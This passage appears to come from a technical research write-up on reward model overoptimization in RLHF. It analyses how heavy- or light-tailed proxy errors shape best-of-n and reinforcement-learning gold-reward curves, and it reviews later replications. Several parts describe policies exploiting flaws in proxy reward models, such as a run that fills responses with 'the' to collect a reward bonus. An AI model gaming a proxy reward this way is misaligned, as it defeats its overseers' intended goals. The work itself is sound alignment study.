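The way the best-of-n gap grows with n gives a second route from gap to tail, and this one does not use ψ. It therefore still works for heavy-tailed errors. The rule comes from *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, in which Zhang, Li and colleagues describe tails with a single exponent θ. A score is sub-Weibull with exponent θ if, for some scale s,

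chance that |X| is at least x ≤ 2 exp(−(x/s)^θ)

Normal tails have θ = 2, exponential tails have θ = 1, and tails with θ below 1 are heavy. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best-of-n gain is at most of order (log n)^(1/θ).

They apply the rule to the reward that best-of-n selects on, but it also covers the proxy error. The chosen response's error cannot exceed the largest error among the n candidates, so it is enough to bound the average of that largest error.

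For θ of at least 1, the proof takes three steps. Choose s so that the average of exp((|X|/s)^θ) − 1 is at most 1 for a single response, and let M be the largest |X|/s among the n candidates. The average of exp(M^θ) − 1 is then at most n, since the largest of n positive numbers is no greater than their sum. Because exp(m^θ) − 1 is a convex function of m, applying it to the average of M gives at most the average of the function, which is at most n. Solving for the average of M gives

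average of the largest error ≤ s × (log(1 + n))^(1/θ)

For θ below 1, the function is convex only above a certain point. Zhang and colleagues handle this by replacing the 1 inside the logarithm with a larger constant, which leaves the growth rate unchanged.

The growth rate cannot be improved. If the chance of an error above x is exactly exp(−(x/s)^θ), each response has a 1/n chance of exceeding s(log n)^(1/θ). The chance that at least one of the n responses exceeds this value is more than 63%, so the expected largest error is at least 63% of it.

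K is close to log n when n is large, so (log n)^(1/θ) grows like d^(2/θ). A gap that kept growing like d^p would therefore require θ to be at most 2/p. The table shows the fastest growth, which occurs when best-of-n selects directly on the error.

| Upper tail of the error | θ | Growth in d | Gain at n = 60,000 relative to n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | d | 1.3 times |
| Exponential | 1 | d² | 1.6 times |
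| Chance of exceeding x is exp(−√x) | 1/2 | d⁴ | 2.4 times |
| Chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ | None | Exponential in d² | 4.3 times |

Over the same range, the illustrative gap of 0.4d + 0.12d² grows by a factor of 1.5, which is between the factors for the normal and exponential cases. Its local exponent there is about 1.45. The exponent approaches 2 as d grows, which gives θ = 1, in agreement with the sub-gamma calculation.

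The fitted best-of-n formula therefore never requires a heavy-tailed error, however far we extend it. Kwa and colleagues mention that OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors, which would explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. If best-of-n were selecting strongly for such errors, the gap should eventually grow faster than d², but the fitted formula has no term of higher order than d². Heavy-tailed errors could still exist among responses that best-of-n doesn't tend to choose.

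Best-of-n is a fairly mild optimizer even when tails are heavy, because it can't multiply the probability of any response by more than n. A KL limit alone allows much larger increases for very rare responses. For example, a policy that returns the best of 60,000 responses one time in ten, and an ordinary sample otherwise, has a K of at most 1 nat. If it selects on the error, the average error rises by 0.43 for a standard normal error, 1.06 for an exponential error with mean 1, and 13.4 for an error with tail exp(−√x). The last figure grows without limit as n increases with K held at 1 nat. Zhang and colleagues use the same construction to show that KL-based limits fail for θ below 1.

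### What happens when experimenters make the tails heavier

Zhang and colleagues also changed the tails of a proxy and measured the effect on training. They raised the absolute value of each proxy score to a power κ of 1, 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. If the original scores are sub-Gaussian, the new ones are sub-Weibull with θ = 2/κ, so κ = 8 gives θ = 1/4. The transformation greatly stretches the largest scores but never changes which of two responses scores higher.

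The policy had 1.5 billion parameters and the proxy reward model had 0.5 billion. A stronger reward model with 1.7 billion parameters, not used in training, supplied the gold reward. With a KL penalty and κ above 1, gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference policy, while proxy reward generally kept rising. With a penalty based on Rényi divergence instead, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more severely, gold reward usually rose and then levelled off.

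Heavy tails can thus produce overoptimization in reinforcement learning. The experiment does not show that heavy tails caused the overoptimization in the original curves, and Zhang and colleagues do not suggest that ordinary reward models have such tails.

Like recalibration, this transformation would leave best-of-n's gold curve unchanged, so we can't infer the error's tail from the shape of that curve alone and need the proxy-gold gap. Recalibration by a constant changes a and b but not the exponent in the limit, whereas a transformation like this one changes all three.

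### Testing the level as well as the shape

The shape of the gap shows whether the implied σ is rising, but we need an independent estimate of σ to tell whether it has risen too far. The within-prompt standard deviation of the error is a convenient minimum for σ, and best-of-n experiments already provide the data to compute it.

Suppose that it is 0.9. The illustrative gap then compares with the corresponding ceiling as follows.

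| | Gap | Implied sigma | Ceiling for σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 1.27 |
| n = 100 | 1.19 | 0.44 | 2.42 |
| n = 1,000 | 1.68 | 0.49 | 3.09 |
| n = 60,000 (10 nats) | 2.46 | 0.55 | 4.02 |

The implied sigma rises by half between d = 1 and 10 nats, but the gap at 10 nats is only 61% of the ceiling. The results in this range are consistent with a sub-Gaussian error, or even a normal one. If the formula continued to hold, the gap would cross the ceiling at 53 nats, which would require more than 10²³ samples per prompt.

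If the standard deviation had been 0.5, the implied sigma would have exceeded it at about 6.6 nats, or n of roughly 2,000. That would have ruled out a normal error but not a skewed sub-Gaussian one.

No finite set of measurements can rule out every sub-Gaussian error, because a normal error whose standard deviation equals the largest implied σ in the data satisfies all the lower limits on ψ. Experiments can exclude particular values of σ, but excluding all of them requires an assumption about what happens beyond the data.

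### Why the inference works in only one direction

If the gap grew faster than d at every scale, the implied sigma would grow without bound, and the error could not be sub-Gaussian. Faster growth over a limited range does not rule out a sub-Gaussian error. In the earlier example where 1% of responses exploit a flaw in the proxy, the gap grows roughly like d⁴ between n = 10 and n = 100, although no error exceeds 3. The gap levels off once best-of-n almost always finds an exploit.

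Growth no faster than d, however, does not establish that the error is sub-Gaussian. A standard lemma, included in an appendix to Mroueh's paper, shows that a bound on ψ is equivalent to the corresponding bound on the shift holding for every policy with finite KL divergence. A single policy above the line would therefore disprove the assumed tail, but an experiment that finds only policies below it leaves the rest unchecked. Because the optimizer in these experiments maximizes proxy reward rather than error, the unchecked policies include those that would select most strongly for error.

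Suppose proxy reward is standard normal and gold reward is half the proxy reward plus an independent term with mean zero. This term is usually small but has a power-law tail on the negative side, representing occasional disastrous mistakes that the proxy does not detect. The error then has a heavy upper tail, and ψ is infinite for every positive t. Best-of-n does not select for these mistakes because they are independent of proxy reward. At n = 1,000, the gap is 1.62, half the gain in proxy reward, and the implied sigma is 0.47. The gap is almost linear in d, and gold reward rises steadily.

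Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that proxy reward can be light-tailed when gold reward and the error are both heavy-tailed, as in this example, but they consider this unusual and do not expect it in practice. Their expectation seems reasonable when gold reward is the output of a neural network similar to the proxy, but less so when it stands for real consequences, which can be far worse than the proxy's range of scores can reflect.

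With a synthetic gold model, experimenters could reduce this blind spot by ranking the same responses by their error, U − V, instead of by proxy reward. For a normal error, the implied sigma from this ranking would be 92% to 95% of the true σ for n between 10 and 60,000. For an exponential error with mean 1, it would rise from 1.2 at n = 10 to 2.4 at n = 60,000. In the example with unnoticed disasters, this ranking would reveal them as soon as the samples contained any.

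## Testing the tail reading against samples and other explanations

The proxy-gold gap sets a minimum on how heavy the error's tail is, but sampling responses and looking at their scores is a more direct test. Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores of two reward models and found light tails. They count an exponential tail as light, so their finding is compatible with the tail that the best-of-n formula implies. Some explanations for the fall in gold reward also involve no unusual tail.

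### Theorems on heavy and light tails

The earlier heavy-tail construction reweights a distribution of scores, and Kwa and colleagues had to show that a language model can do the same. A model writes one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of finished responses can therefore be produced by a rule for choosing each next token, at the same KL divergence. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy with almost no KL divergence has a proxy reward as high as we like. If the gold reward is light-tailed, its average under that policy stays close to the starting level. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

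If the tail is light, a bounded KL allows only a bounded shift, because the earlier inequality gives a finite bound whenever ψ(t) is finite for some positive t.

Kwa and colleagues also assume that the error is independent of gold reward, because a limited error alone does not guarantee a good outcome. Exponential tilting by the proxy U weights outcomes by exp(tU) = exp(tV) × exp(tX), where V is gold reward and X is the error. Since X is independent of V, this changes the distribution of V exactly as tilting by V alone would. Average gold reward then rises with t, because its derivative with respect to t is the variance of gold reward under the tilted policy.

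They also study a policy that samples only responses with a proxy reward above some threshold, which resembles best-of-n. As the threshold rises, average gold reward returns to its starting level if the error is independent and heavy-tailed and gold reward has a sufficiently lighter tail. Average gold reward instead grows without limit if gold reward has no maximum and the error's tail is lighter than every exponential.

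An exponential error falls between the cases covered by these two theorems. Suppose gold reward is standard normal and the independent error is exponential with mean 1. A response with gold reward v needs an error of at least t − v to pass a threshold t, which has probability proportional to e^v. Selecting responses that pass a high threshold therefore weights the gold distribution by about e^v, so average gold reward levels off at 1 as the threshold rises.

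| Independent error, standard normal gold reward | Gold reward under ever stronger selection |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises without limit |
| Exponential with mean 1 | Levels off at 1 |
| Power law | Rises, then returns to its starting level |

Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with independent errors and n up to 65,536. Gold reward kept rising with normal errors. With lognormal errors and two kinds of power-law error, it rose at first and then declined, with the decline usually starting at an n between about 100 and 1,000. Gold reward never rose significantly when the error was so heavy-tailed that its variance was infinite.

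A reinforcement-learning test used a reward model's score as the gold reward, and that score plus a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" as the proxy reward. The training adjusted its KL penalty to keep the policy's KL divergence near a target of 0.5. The proxy reward eventually passed a billion, and the policy filled its responses with "the". According to the paper, clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

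### What the sampled scores looked like

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, which they generated with Llama 7B-chat, starting each from five random tokens.

The tests used two kinds of plot. A quantile plot compares the sorted scores with the values expected from a chosen distribution, and a straight line means a good match. A Hill plot shows the average difference between the logarithms of the k largest scores and the logarithm of the next largest, for many values of k. For a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/xᵃ, the plot settles near 1/a, whereas for a lighter tail it keeps drifting.

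| Reward model and text | Quantile plots | Hill plot |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, random tokens | Approximately normal | Not reported |
| Starling, random tokens | Heavier than normal, with one outlier on the exponential plot | Near 0.20 in places, but unstable |
| Starling, text from Llama | Approximately normal, and lighter than exponential | Never settles |

Kwa and colleagues consider the second row ambiguous and give more weight to the third, because a real reference policy resembles Llama more than a random token generator. They also searched directly for high-scoring text, but the text they found scored too low and was too improbable to give a policy much reward at low KL.

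These are scores, not errors. Kwa and colleagues infer that the errors are probably light-tailed too, but the step from scores to errors requires information about gold reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average of exp(t(U − V)) ≤ √(average of exp(2tU)) × √(average of exp(−2tV))

so the error has a light upper tail if the proxy has a light upper tail and gold reward has a light lower tail. Their samples address only the first condition.

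A sample of 16,000 responses can test the tail only up to a KL divergence of about 8.7 nats, the value for best-of-16,000 sampling, and a reinforcement-learning policy can go well beyond that. Pooling texts with different openings is also a problem because it mixes many score distributions, while the bound depends on the scores for one prompt at a time.

### Newer reward models

Later measurements mostly support the claim that ordinary reward scores have light upper tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examines scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. In nine examples beyond the initial two, the bulk of the distribution was skewed or had several peaks, but the top 20% of scores closely followed a normal curve.

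*BEACON* (2025), which proposes a stopping rule for sampling, describes scores from a Nemotron reward model as approximately normal for a typical prompt, but some prompts produced outliers with very low scores. If such a model supplied the gold reward, a proxy that missed those low scores would make large positive errors on those responses. The lower tail of the gold reward therefore deserves as much attention as the upper tail of the proxy.

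In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang and colleagues also say that open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompt. The scores from their 0.5-billion-parameter proxy looked close to normally distributed before they stretched them. In another experiment, they trained a policy to exploit weaknesses in a Skywork reward model. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a normal distribution's. But ψ concerns the reference policy, and heavier tails after training do not show that rewards for the reference policy's responses were also heavy-tailed.

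Hsu and colleagues drew 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts and found tails ranging from light to heavy, but by "heavy" they mean that many responses score close to the maximum. They also rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1. Since a bounded score is always sub-Gaussian, their result gives no evidence about enormous errors.

Estimates of tail shape are also easy to get wrong. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, the standard model for values above a high threshold, to toxicity scores. The distribution's tail index ξ is positive for a power-law tail, zero for an exponential tail and negative for a bounded one. Adding noise to one language model's inputs seemed to raise ξ by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000 prompts.

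The toxicity classifier's probability scale produced a second false sign of a heavy tail. On that scale, the estimates of ξ were between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean an extremely heavy tail. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds and raised the threshold to the top 1%, the estimates were between −0.18 and 0.00. Zhou also points out that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted this distribution nor checked whether their conclusion was stable across thresholds.

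Even an accurate estimate of ξ would not settle the comparison with the square-root bound, because in the limit ξ is zero for both normal and exponential tails. It is also zero for a lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed by Kwa and colleagues' definition. At a practical threshold, a normal distribution gives a slightly negative ξ, roughly −0.1 for the top 1%. By Zhou's formula, distinguishing this from zero takes about 800 scores above the threshold, or 80,000 responses to one prompt.

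### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Gao and colleagues explain their curves without estimating tails. They attribute the difference between the proxy and gold slopes to regressional Goodhart (selection on noise) and most of the β term to extremal Goodhart (failure on unfamiliar responses). Both names come from Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 classification of four types of Goodhart effect.

Their recalibration makes the difference in slopes hard to interpret, because rescaling the proxy can remove the difference without reducing the proxy's noise, as halving the scores did in the earlier example. If the proxy curve is still steeper after recalibration, the cause must include either a mismatch in units or something other than independent normal noise.

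Causal Goodhart, another of the four types, would look the same as regressional Goodhart on these curves. Informative answers tend to be better and longer, so a proxy may learn to reward length. Selecting for length then produces answers that are longer but no more informative, so gold reward again rises by less than proxy reward.

Gao and colleagues interpret the decline in β as proxies get larger as a gradual gain in robustness. Their calculation for replacing the proxy during training fits the distinction between regressional and extremal Goodhart, because each replacement reduces the loss from the β term and leaves the α term unchanged.

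### Why normal noise cannot make gold reward fall

The earlier result that independent normal noise cannot make gold reward fall assumed a normally distributed gold reward. It also holds for a gold reward with any other distribution. Let the error have variance s². Among responses with proxy reward u, the probability of gold reward v is proportional to

p(v) × exp(−(u − v)²/(2s²))

where p(v) is its probability under the reference policy. After we expand the square, the only factor that involves both u and v is exp(uv/s²). Raising u therefore tilts the distribution of gold reward upward, and the average increases at the rate

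(variance of gold reward given u) / s²

which is never negative. Best-of-n chooses higher values of u as n grows, so average gold reward can't fall. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses the same tilting argument. It also considers answers that are simply right or wrong, with equally noisy scores for both kinds. The share of wrong answers that best-of-n returns then shrinks toward zero, roughly like exp(−√(2 log n)/s).

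The measured fall therefore shows that the error is not normal, not independent of gold reward, or both. An independent error with an exponential distribution could not cause the fall either, because the average of a normally distributed gold reward would level off instead of falling. Other independent errors, even bounded ones, can make average gold reward peak and then fall. Suppose gold reward is standard normal and the error is 10 for one response in a thousand and 0 for the rest. Average gold reward is 2.3 at n = 100 but 0.9 at n = 3,000, because best-of-n at the larger n usually picks from the few responses with the large error.

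Under best-of-n, an error independent of gold reward could not push gold reward below its starting level, even if the error were heavy-tailed. Best-of-n multiplies each response's probability by a factor that rises with its proxy score. If the error is independent, responses with higher gold reward tend to have higher proxy scores, so best-of-n favours them on average. A best-of-n gold curve that drops below its starting level would therefore rule out any independent error, whatever its tail.

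Kwa and colleagues also think that dependence between the error and gold reward explains the measured fall. They found light tails, and a light-tailed error that is independent of gold reward cannot make gold reward fall under exponential tilting. They suggest that text with a very high error may activate features in the proxy that are themselves undesirable.

The dependence between proxy error and gold reward can be subtle. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, gold reward is standard normal, and the proxy adds normal noise with variance 4 only when gold reward lies between −1 and 1. The proxy is right on average at every level of gold reward, and the error is sub-Gaussian. Yet average gold reward falls from about 0.9 among responses with a proxy score of 2 to about 0.3 among those with a score of 4, because most of the latter are mediocre responses with lucky noise. Kwa and colleagues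 give the limit of this average at very high proxy scores as zero. The limit is 1, because among responses that receive noise, those with gold reward near 1 need the least of it to score very high, but gold reward still doesn't grow without limit.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, find the same effect for right and wrong answers. Suppose proxy scores are normal within each group, with a higher mean for right answers and a larger spread for wrong ones. Accuracy improves from n = 1 to n = 2 because of the difference in means, but for very large n the larger spread means that the top score almost always belongs to a wrong answer, and accuracy falls to zero. Every distribution in this example is normal or a mixture of two normals, so the error is sub-Gaussian.

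Yano and colleagues estimate that the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at

n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, the formula gives n = 259. It uses a large-n approximation that overstates the maxima of normal samples. With the exact expected maxima, the crossing requires about 1,400 answers of each kind. Yano and colleagues present the formula as a rough scale, not as the best n.

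### Gold reward by proxy rank

These examples produce a peak in different ways, but a best-of-n gold curve depends on only one thing. Let q be a response's proxy rank, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let m(q) be the average gold reward of responses at that rank. The winner's rank is below q only if all n ranks are, which has probability qⁿ. The winner's rank therefore has density n qⁿ⁻¹, and

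gold reward at n = ∫ m(q) × n qⁿ⁻¹ dq, for q from 0 to 1

Khalaf and colleagues use this density in their analysis of peaks, and the rank weights in the best-of-n estimator are the density's finite-sample version. The top 1% of ranks receive 63% of the weight at n = 100, as do the top 0.1% at n = 1,000.

The complete gold curve and m(q) contain the same information, because no two different functions m(q) give the same averages at every n. The spread of gold reward around m(q) doesn't affect the curve. The best-of-n curve therefore shows how average gold reward depends on proxy rank, but it can't reveal rare disasters that are equally common at every rank.

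For an example that matches the published formula, let proxy reward U be standard normal and let gold reward be

V = 0.8U − 0.15(U² − 1)

Gold reward rises with proxy reward up to U = 2.67, then falls. The last column shows a curve of the form Gao and colleagues fitted, with α = 1.173 and β = 0.289.

| n | Proxy reward | Gold reward | d(α − βd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
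| 100 | 2.51 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| 60,000 | 4.27 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Gold reward peaks near n = 180, and the formula is within about 0.01 of the actual gold reward at every n in the table. Exponential tilting gives the formula exactly. Tilting U by t raises its mean to t and gives a KL divergence of K = t²/2, so gold reward becomes 0.8√(2K) − 0.3K, or d(1.131 − 0.3d), where d = √K.

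The error in this example is

X = U − V = 0.2U + 0.15(U² − 1)

For large x, the error exceeds x mainly when U is above about √(x/0.15). The chance of this shrinks roughly like exp(−x/0.3), as in an exponential tail with mean 0.3. The log-moment-generating function confirms it:

ψ(t) = −0.15t − ½ log(1 − 0.3t) + 0.02t²/(1 − 0.3t)

This is finite only for t below 1/0.3, or 3.33. The coefficient 0.15 on the squared term produces both the downward bend in gold reward and the exponential tail in the error, so the two readings describe the same thing here. Fitting ad + bd² to the gap at n = 100 and n = 60,000 gives b = 0.31, close to the true mean of the tail.

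Someone who sampled only the proxy scores would see an exactly normal distribution, so the light tails that Kwa and colleagues found in reward scores are compatible with an error whose average grows linearly with K.

The agreement between the curve's bend and the error's tail depends on the quadratic continuing beyond the data. If gold reward instead stopped changing once U passed 5 or −5, average gold reward at n = 60,000 would change by less than 0.003, because the best of 60,000 samples has a proxy score above 5 less than 2% of the time. But the error would then grow only in proportion to U at the extremes, so it would be sub-Gaussian.

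*Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from a model in which proxy reward is a function of gold reward. Its main finding is that the proxy's errors on high-reward responses cause most of the loss in performance. Performance can look acceptable at small KL and collapse as KL grows. Best-of-n depends on how the proxy orders those responses, so a proxy that ranks them correctly can't make gold reward fall, however much it stretches their scores.

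### Skewness without a heavy tail

A gap with a term proportional to K can also arise from skewness in ordinary responses. Take any score with standard deviation s and third cumulant κ₃, the average cube of its distance from the mean. For small t,

ψ(t) ≈ s²t²/2 + κ₃t³/6

Under exponential tilting, the gain is the derivative of ψ, and K is t times the gain minus ψ(t):

gain ≈ s²t + κ₃t²/2

K ≈ s²t²/2 + κ₃t³/3

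Solving the second equation for t gives t ≈ √(2K)/s − 2κ₃K/(3s⁴). Substituting this into the first gives

gain ≈ s√(2K) + κ₃K/(3s²)

The plot of a positively skewed score against d therefore bends upward, even if the score is bounded. The next table compares an exponential score with a score that takes only two values.

The two-valued score is 2.41 above its mean with probability 14.6% and 0.41 below it otherwise. Both scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a third cumulant of 2.

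| K in nats | s√(2K) | With the skewness term | Two-valued score | Exponential score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 2.41 | 3.51 |
| 10 | 4.47 | 11.14 | 2.41 | 12.61 |

At 0.1 nats, the two scores are almost indistinguishable, and both lie above the straight line. By 2 nats, the two-valued score has reached its maximum, while the exponential score is still rising. An upward bend at low KL is therefore weak evidence about tails, but it becomes stronger evidence if it continues at larger KL, where the approximation no longer holds.

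Optimizers tilt by proxy reward and not by the error, which changes the coefficients. If proxy reward is normal with standard deviation 1, the gap is approximately

(covariance of X and U) × √(2K) + (covariance of X and U²) × K

In the quadratic example, these covariances are 0.2 and 0.3, and the formula is exact. Experimenters can estimate both covariances from ordinary responses, without any optimization.

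### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The test mostly needs proxy and gold scores for the same responses, which best-of-n experiments already produce. The covariance of gold reward with U² gives a forecast of β from ordinary responses alone. In the quadratic example, an estimate from 10,000 responses would have a standard error of about 0.03, against a true size of 0.3. If the forecast matched the fitted β, the bend would be a property of typical responses. A fitted β well above the forecast would point to rare responses, as extremal Goodhart predicts.

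A plot of average gold reward against proxy rank would show where the relation changes. A gradual curve across all ranks would mean that the proxy is an inaccurate measure of quality throughout its range. A sudden drop within the top 0.1% would better fit a failure on unfamiliar text. Plotting the spread of gold reward at each rank as well would show whether mediocre responses have noisier scores, as in the examples from Kwa and Yano and their colleagues.

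To measure the error's tail, which neither plot does, experimenters would have to rank responses by the error itself, as described earlier, and check whether the average largest error grows like d or like K. They would need to do this separately for each prompt, with tens of thousands of responses, and also examine the lower tail of gold reward.

Finally, retraining the proxy could test whether unfamiliar responses cause the fall. Experimenters could collect new comparisons among responses that the old proxy scores highly, add them to the training data and measure the curve again from the same reference policy. Because more data of any kind improves a proxy, a control proxy would need the same number of extra comparisons among ordinary responses. If β decreased much more with the high-scoring comparisons than in the control, the likely cause would be a lack of training data on high-scoring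 responses.

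## Extrapolating to larger KL and other setups

Gao and colleagues fitted their curves to one family of models over a limited range of KL. They also tested the formulas beyond that data, and later experiments show how far the results apply to other models and training methods.

### The advance prediction and the held-out fits

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula and fitted its coefficients using only data up to n = 1,000, so its predictions for larger n could have failed. The formula nevertheless predicted gold reward up to n = 60,000.

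The new data extended the KL divergence from 5.9 to 10 nats, but this is a modest step in d, from 2.43 to 3.16.

The corresponding test for reinforcement learning is weaker because the high-KL data used in it had also helped to select the formula. Gao and colleagues fitted the coefficients to the low-KL part of each curve and compared the extended fit with the rest. But they had chosen the formula by experimenting with all of their curves, and had rejected one alternative partly because it extrapolated badly.

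The proxy fits failed the same kind of test because their predictions were too low at high KL. An extrapolated proxy-gold gap could therefore stay under the square-root bound even when the real gap would exceed it.

### Three formulas that agree up to 6 nats

A small calculation shows why going from 6 to 10 nats was useful. Suppose the true curve is d(0.8 − 0.15d), the best-of-n example used earlier. We can choose coefficients for two other formulas so that both match this curve exactly at n = 10 and n = 1,000. One has the reinforcement-learning form, and the other is an invented alternative that returns to the starting level at large d and stays there.

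| | d(0.8 − 0.15d) | d(0.666 − 0.260 log d) | 0.874d × exp(−0.287d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 10 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| n = 100 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| n = 1,000 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| n = 60,000 (10 nats) | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| 25 nats | 0.25 | 1.24 | 1.04 |
| 100 nats | −7.0 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The formulas differ by at most 0.03 between n = 10 and n = 1,000, but by up to 0.13 at n = 60,000. If the gold scores of the selected responses have a standard deviation of about 1, an average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of 0.03, which is small enough to distinguish the first formula from the other two at n = 60,000.

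At 25 nats, the first formula predicts that most of the improvement in gold reward has been lost, while the second predicts that gold reward is close to its maximum. The formulas also imply different stopping points, since gold reward peaks at 7 nats under the first, 23 under the second and 12 under the third.

### Why both formulas must eventually fail

Gao and colleagues say that in the limit of optimization the β term produces an "unbounded loss of utility". This cannot be literally true of their experiment. There are only finitely many possible responses, so gold scores have a minimum, and no policy's average can be below it. Both formulas, however, fall below any fixed number if d is large enough.

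Suppose the worst response scores 10 standard deviations below the starting level. The best-of-n formula with α = 0.8 and β = 0.15 reaches that score at 127 nats, and the reinforcement-learning formula with α = 0.6 and β = 0.25 reaches it at about 1,200 nats. With the same coefficients, the reinforcement-learning formula reaches the sub-Gaussian floor calculated earlier only above 10 million nats, so the finite range of scores is a much tighter restriction for reinforcement learning.

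The fitted formula should start to fail well before the average reaches the worst score. As n grows, best-of-n more often returns the response with the highest proxy reward overall, and average gold reward settles at that response's gold score. In the version of the earlier quadratic example where gold reward stops changing at extreme proxy scores, the formula still matches the curve up to n = 60,000. But at 100 nats, the formula gives −17, while the actual average has levelled off at 0.4.

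A new setup may not produce a peak. Khalaf and colleagues list three other possible shapes for a gold curve: a steady rise, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) concludes from their work that an imperfect proxy does not guarantee any one shape. Both the sign and the size of β therefore have to be measured on the new setup.

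### Direct alignment and win rates

Gao and colleagues saw visually similar curves in the WebGPT setting. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested a less similar setup in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Direct alignment methods train a policy on preference pairs without first training a reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, with both measured against the reference policy.

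Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven KL penalty strengths. As the gold reward, they used the models' win rate against the dataset's summaries, as judged by GPT-4. Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased, although the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Most runs with weak penalties performed best after training on only a quarter of the data.

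They then fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to the win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in K, but a quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, did about as well. This supports using d rather than K on the horizontal axis but does not show that the logarithm is right. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points near 50%, so small differences between formulas would be hard to see.

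The proxy-gold comparison doesn't apply to methods like DPO. DPO's implicit reward for a response is the penalty coefficient times log(P/Q), where P and Q are the response's probabilities under the trained and reference policies. By the definition of KL divergence, the average of this reward under the trained policy is the penalty coefficient times the KL divergence between the trained and reference policies. A plot of average implicit reward against KL is therefore a straight line and gives no independent information about the proxy.

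The square-root bound also says little about win rates. Each response's chance of winning lies between 0 and 1, so the earlier limit for bounded scores, with a width of 1, gives

change in win rate ≤ √(K/2)

From a starting win rate of 50%, this limit reaches 100% at K = 0.5 nats, so a peak of any height at a larger KL is compatible with the bound. Even an exact calculation, in which half of the reference policy's responses always win and the rest always lose, allows a 100% win rate at log 2, or 0.69 nats.

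### Replications from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments have reproduced overoptimization with other models, but they provide much less evidence about the formulas.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used PPO to train a 410-million-parameter policy against proxy reward models with 70 million and 160 million parameters. The gold model had 7 billion. They repeated most experiments with eight random seeds. Their runs went past 200 nats of KL, where gold reward in the first round of training dropped sharply and became negative. They did not fit a formula to the curves.

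Aouad and colleagues used more recent models, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192, a KL of 8 nats. At that n, the three formulas in the table above would differ by only 0.06. With 128 test prompts, the standard error would be about 0.09 if the selected responses have a standard deviation of 1, so data of this kind would not distinguish between the formulas.

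In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) replaced the usual scoring model with a judge, a language model that reads two stories and writes which is better. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the gold preferences. They trained the policies with online DPO, which applies DPO to new pairs of responses throughout training. The paper reports results as Elo ratings, which convert win probabilities into points, as in chess.

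In one run, the policy's Elo rating from its proxy judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. At these ratings, the proxy judge would prefer the later policy's story about 72% of the time, and the gold judge would prefer the earlier policy's story about 85% of the time. The two ratings come from separate fits, so subtracting one from the other would not give a proxy-gold gap. An Elo rating is also not an average score over responses, so the square-root bound does not apply to it directly.

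Raychev and colleagues fitted curves against KL but decided not to use them as quantitative evidence. Their stored KL values had been smoothed and otherwise processed in ways they could not fully reconstruct, and some were negative.

| Experiment | Optimizer | Range | Formula for gold reward against KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | DPO, IPO and SLiC | Seven penalty strengths | Reinforcement-learning form, tied with a quadratic in d |
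| Wolf and colleagues | PPO | Beyond 200 nats | None |
| Aouad and colleagues | Best-of-n and tilting | Best-of-n up to 8 nats | Main fits concern the amount of preference data |
| Raychev and colleagues | Online DPO | About 460 steps | Not offered as evidence |

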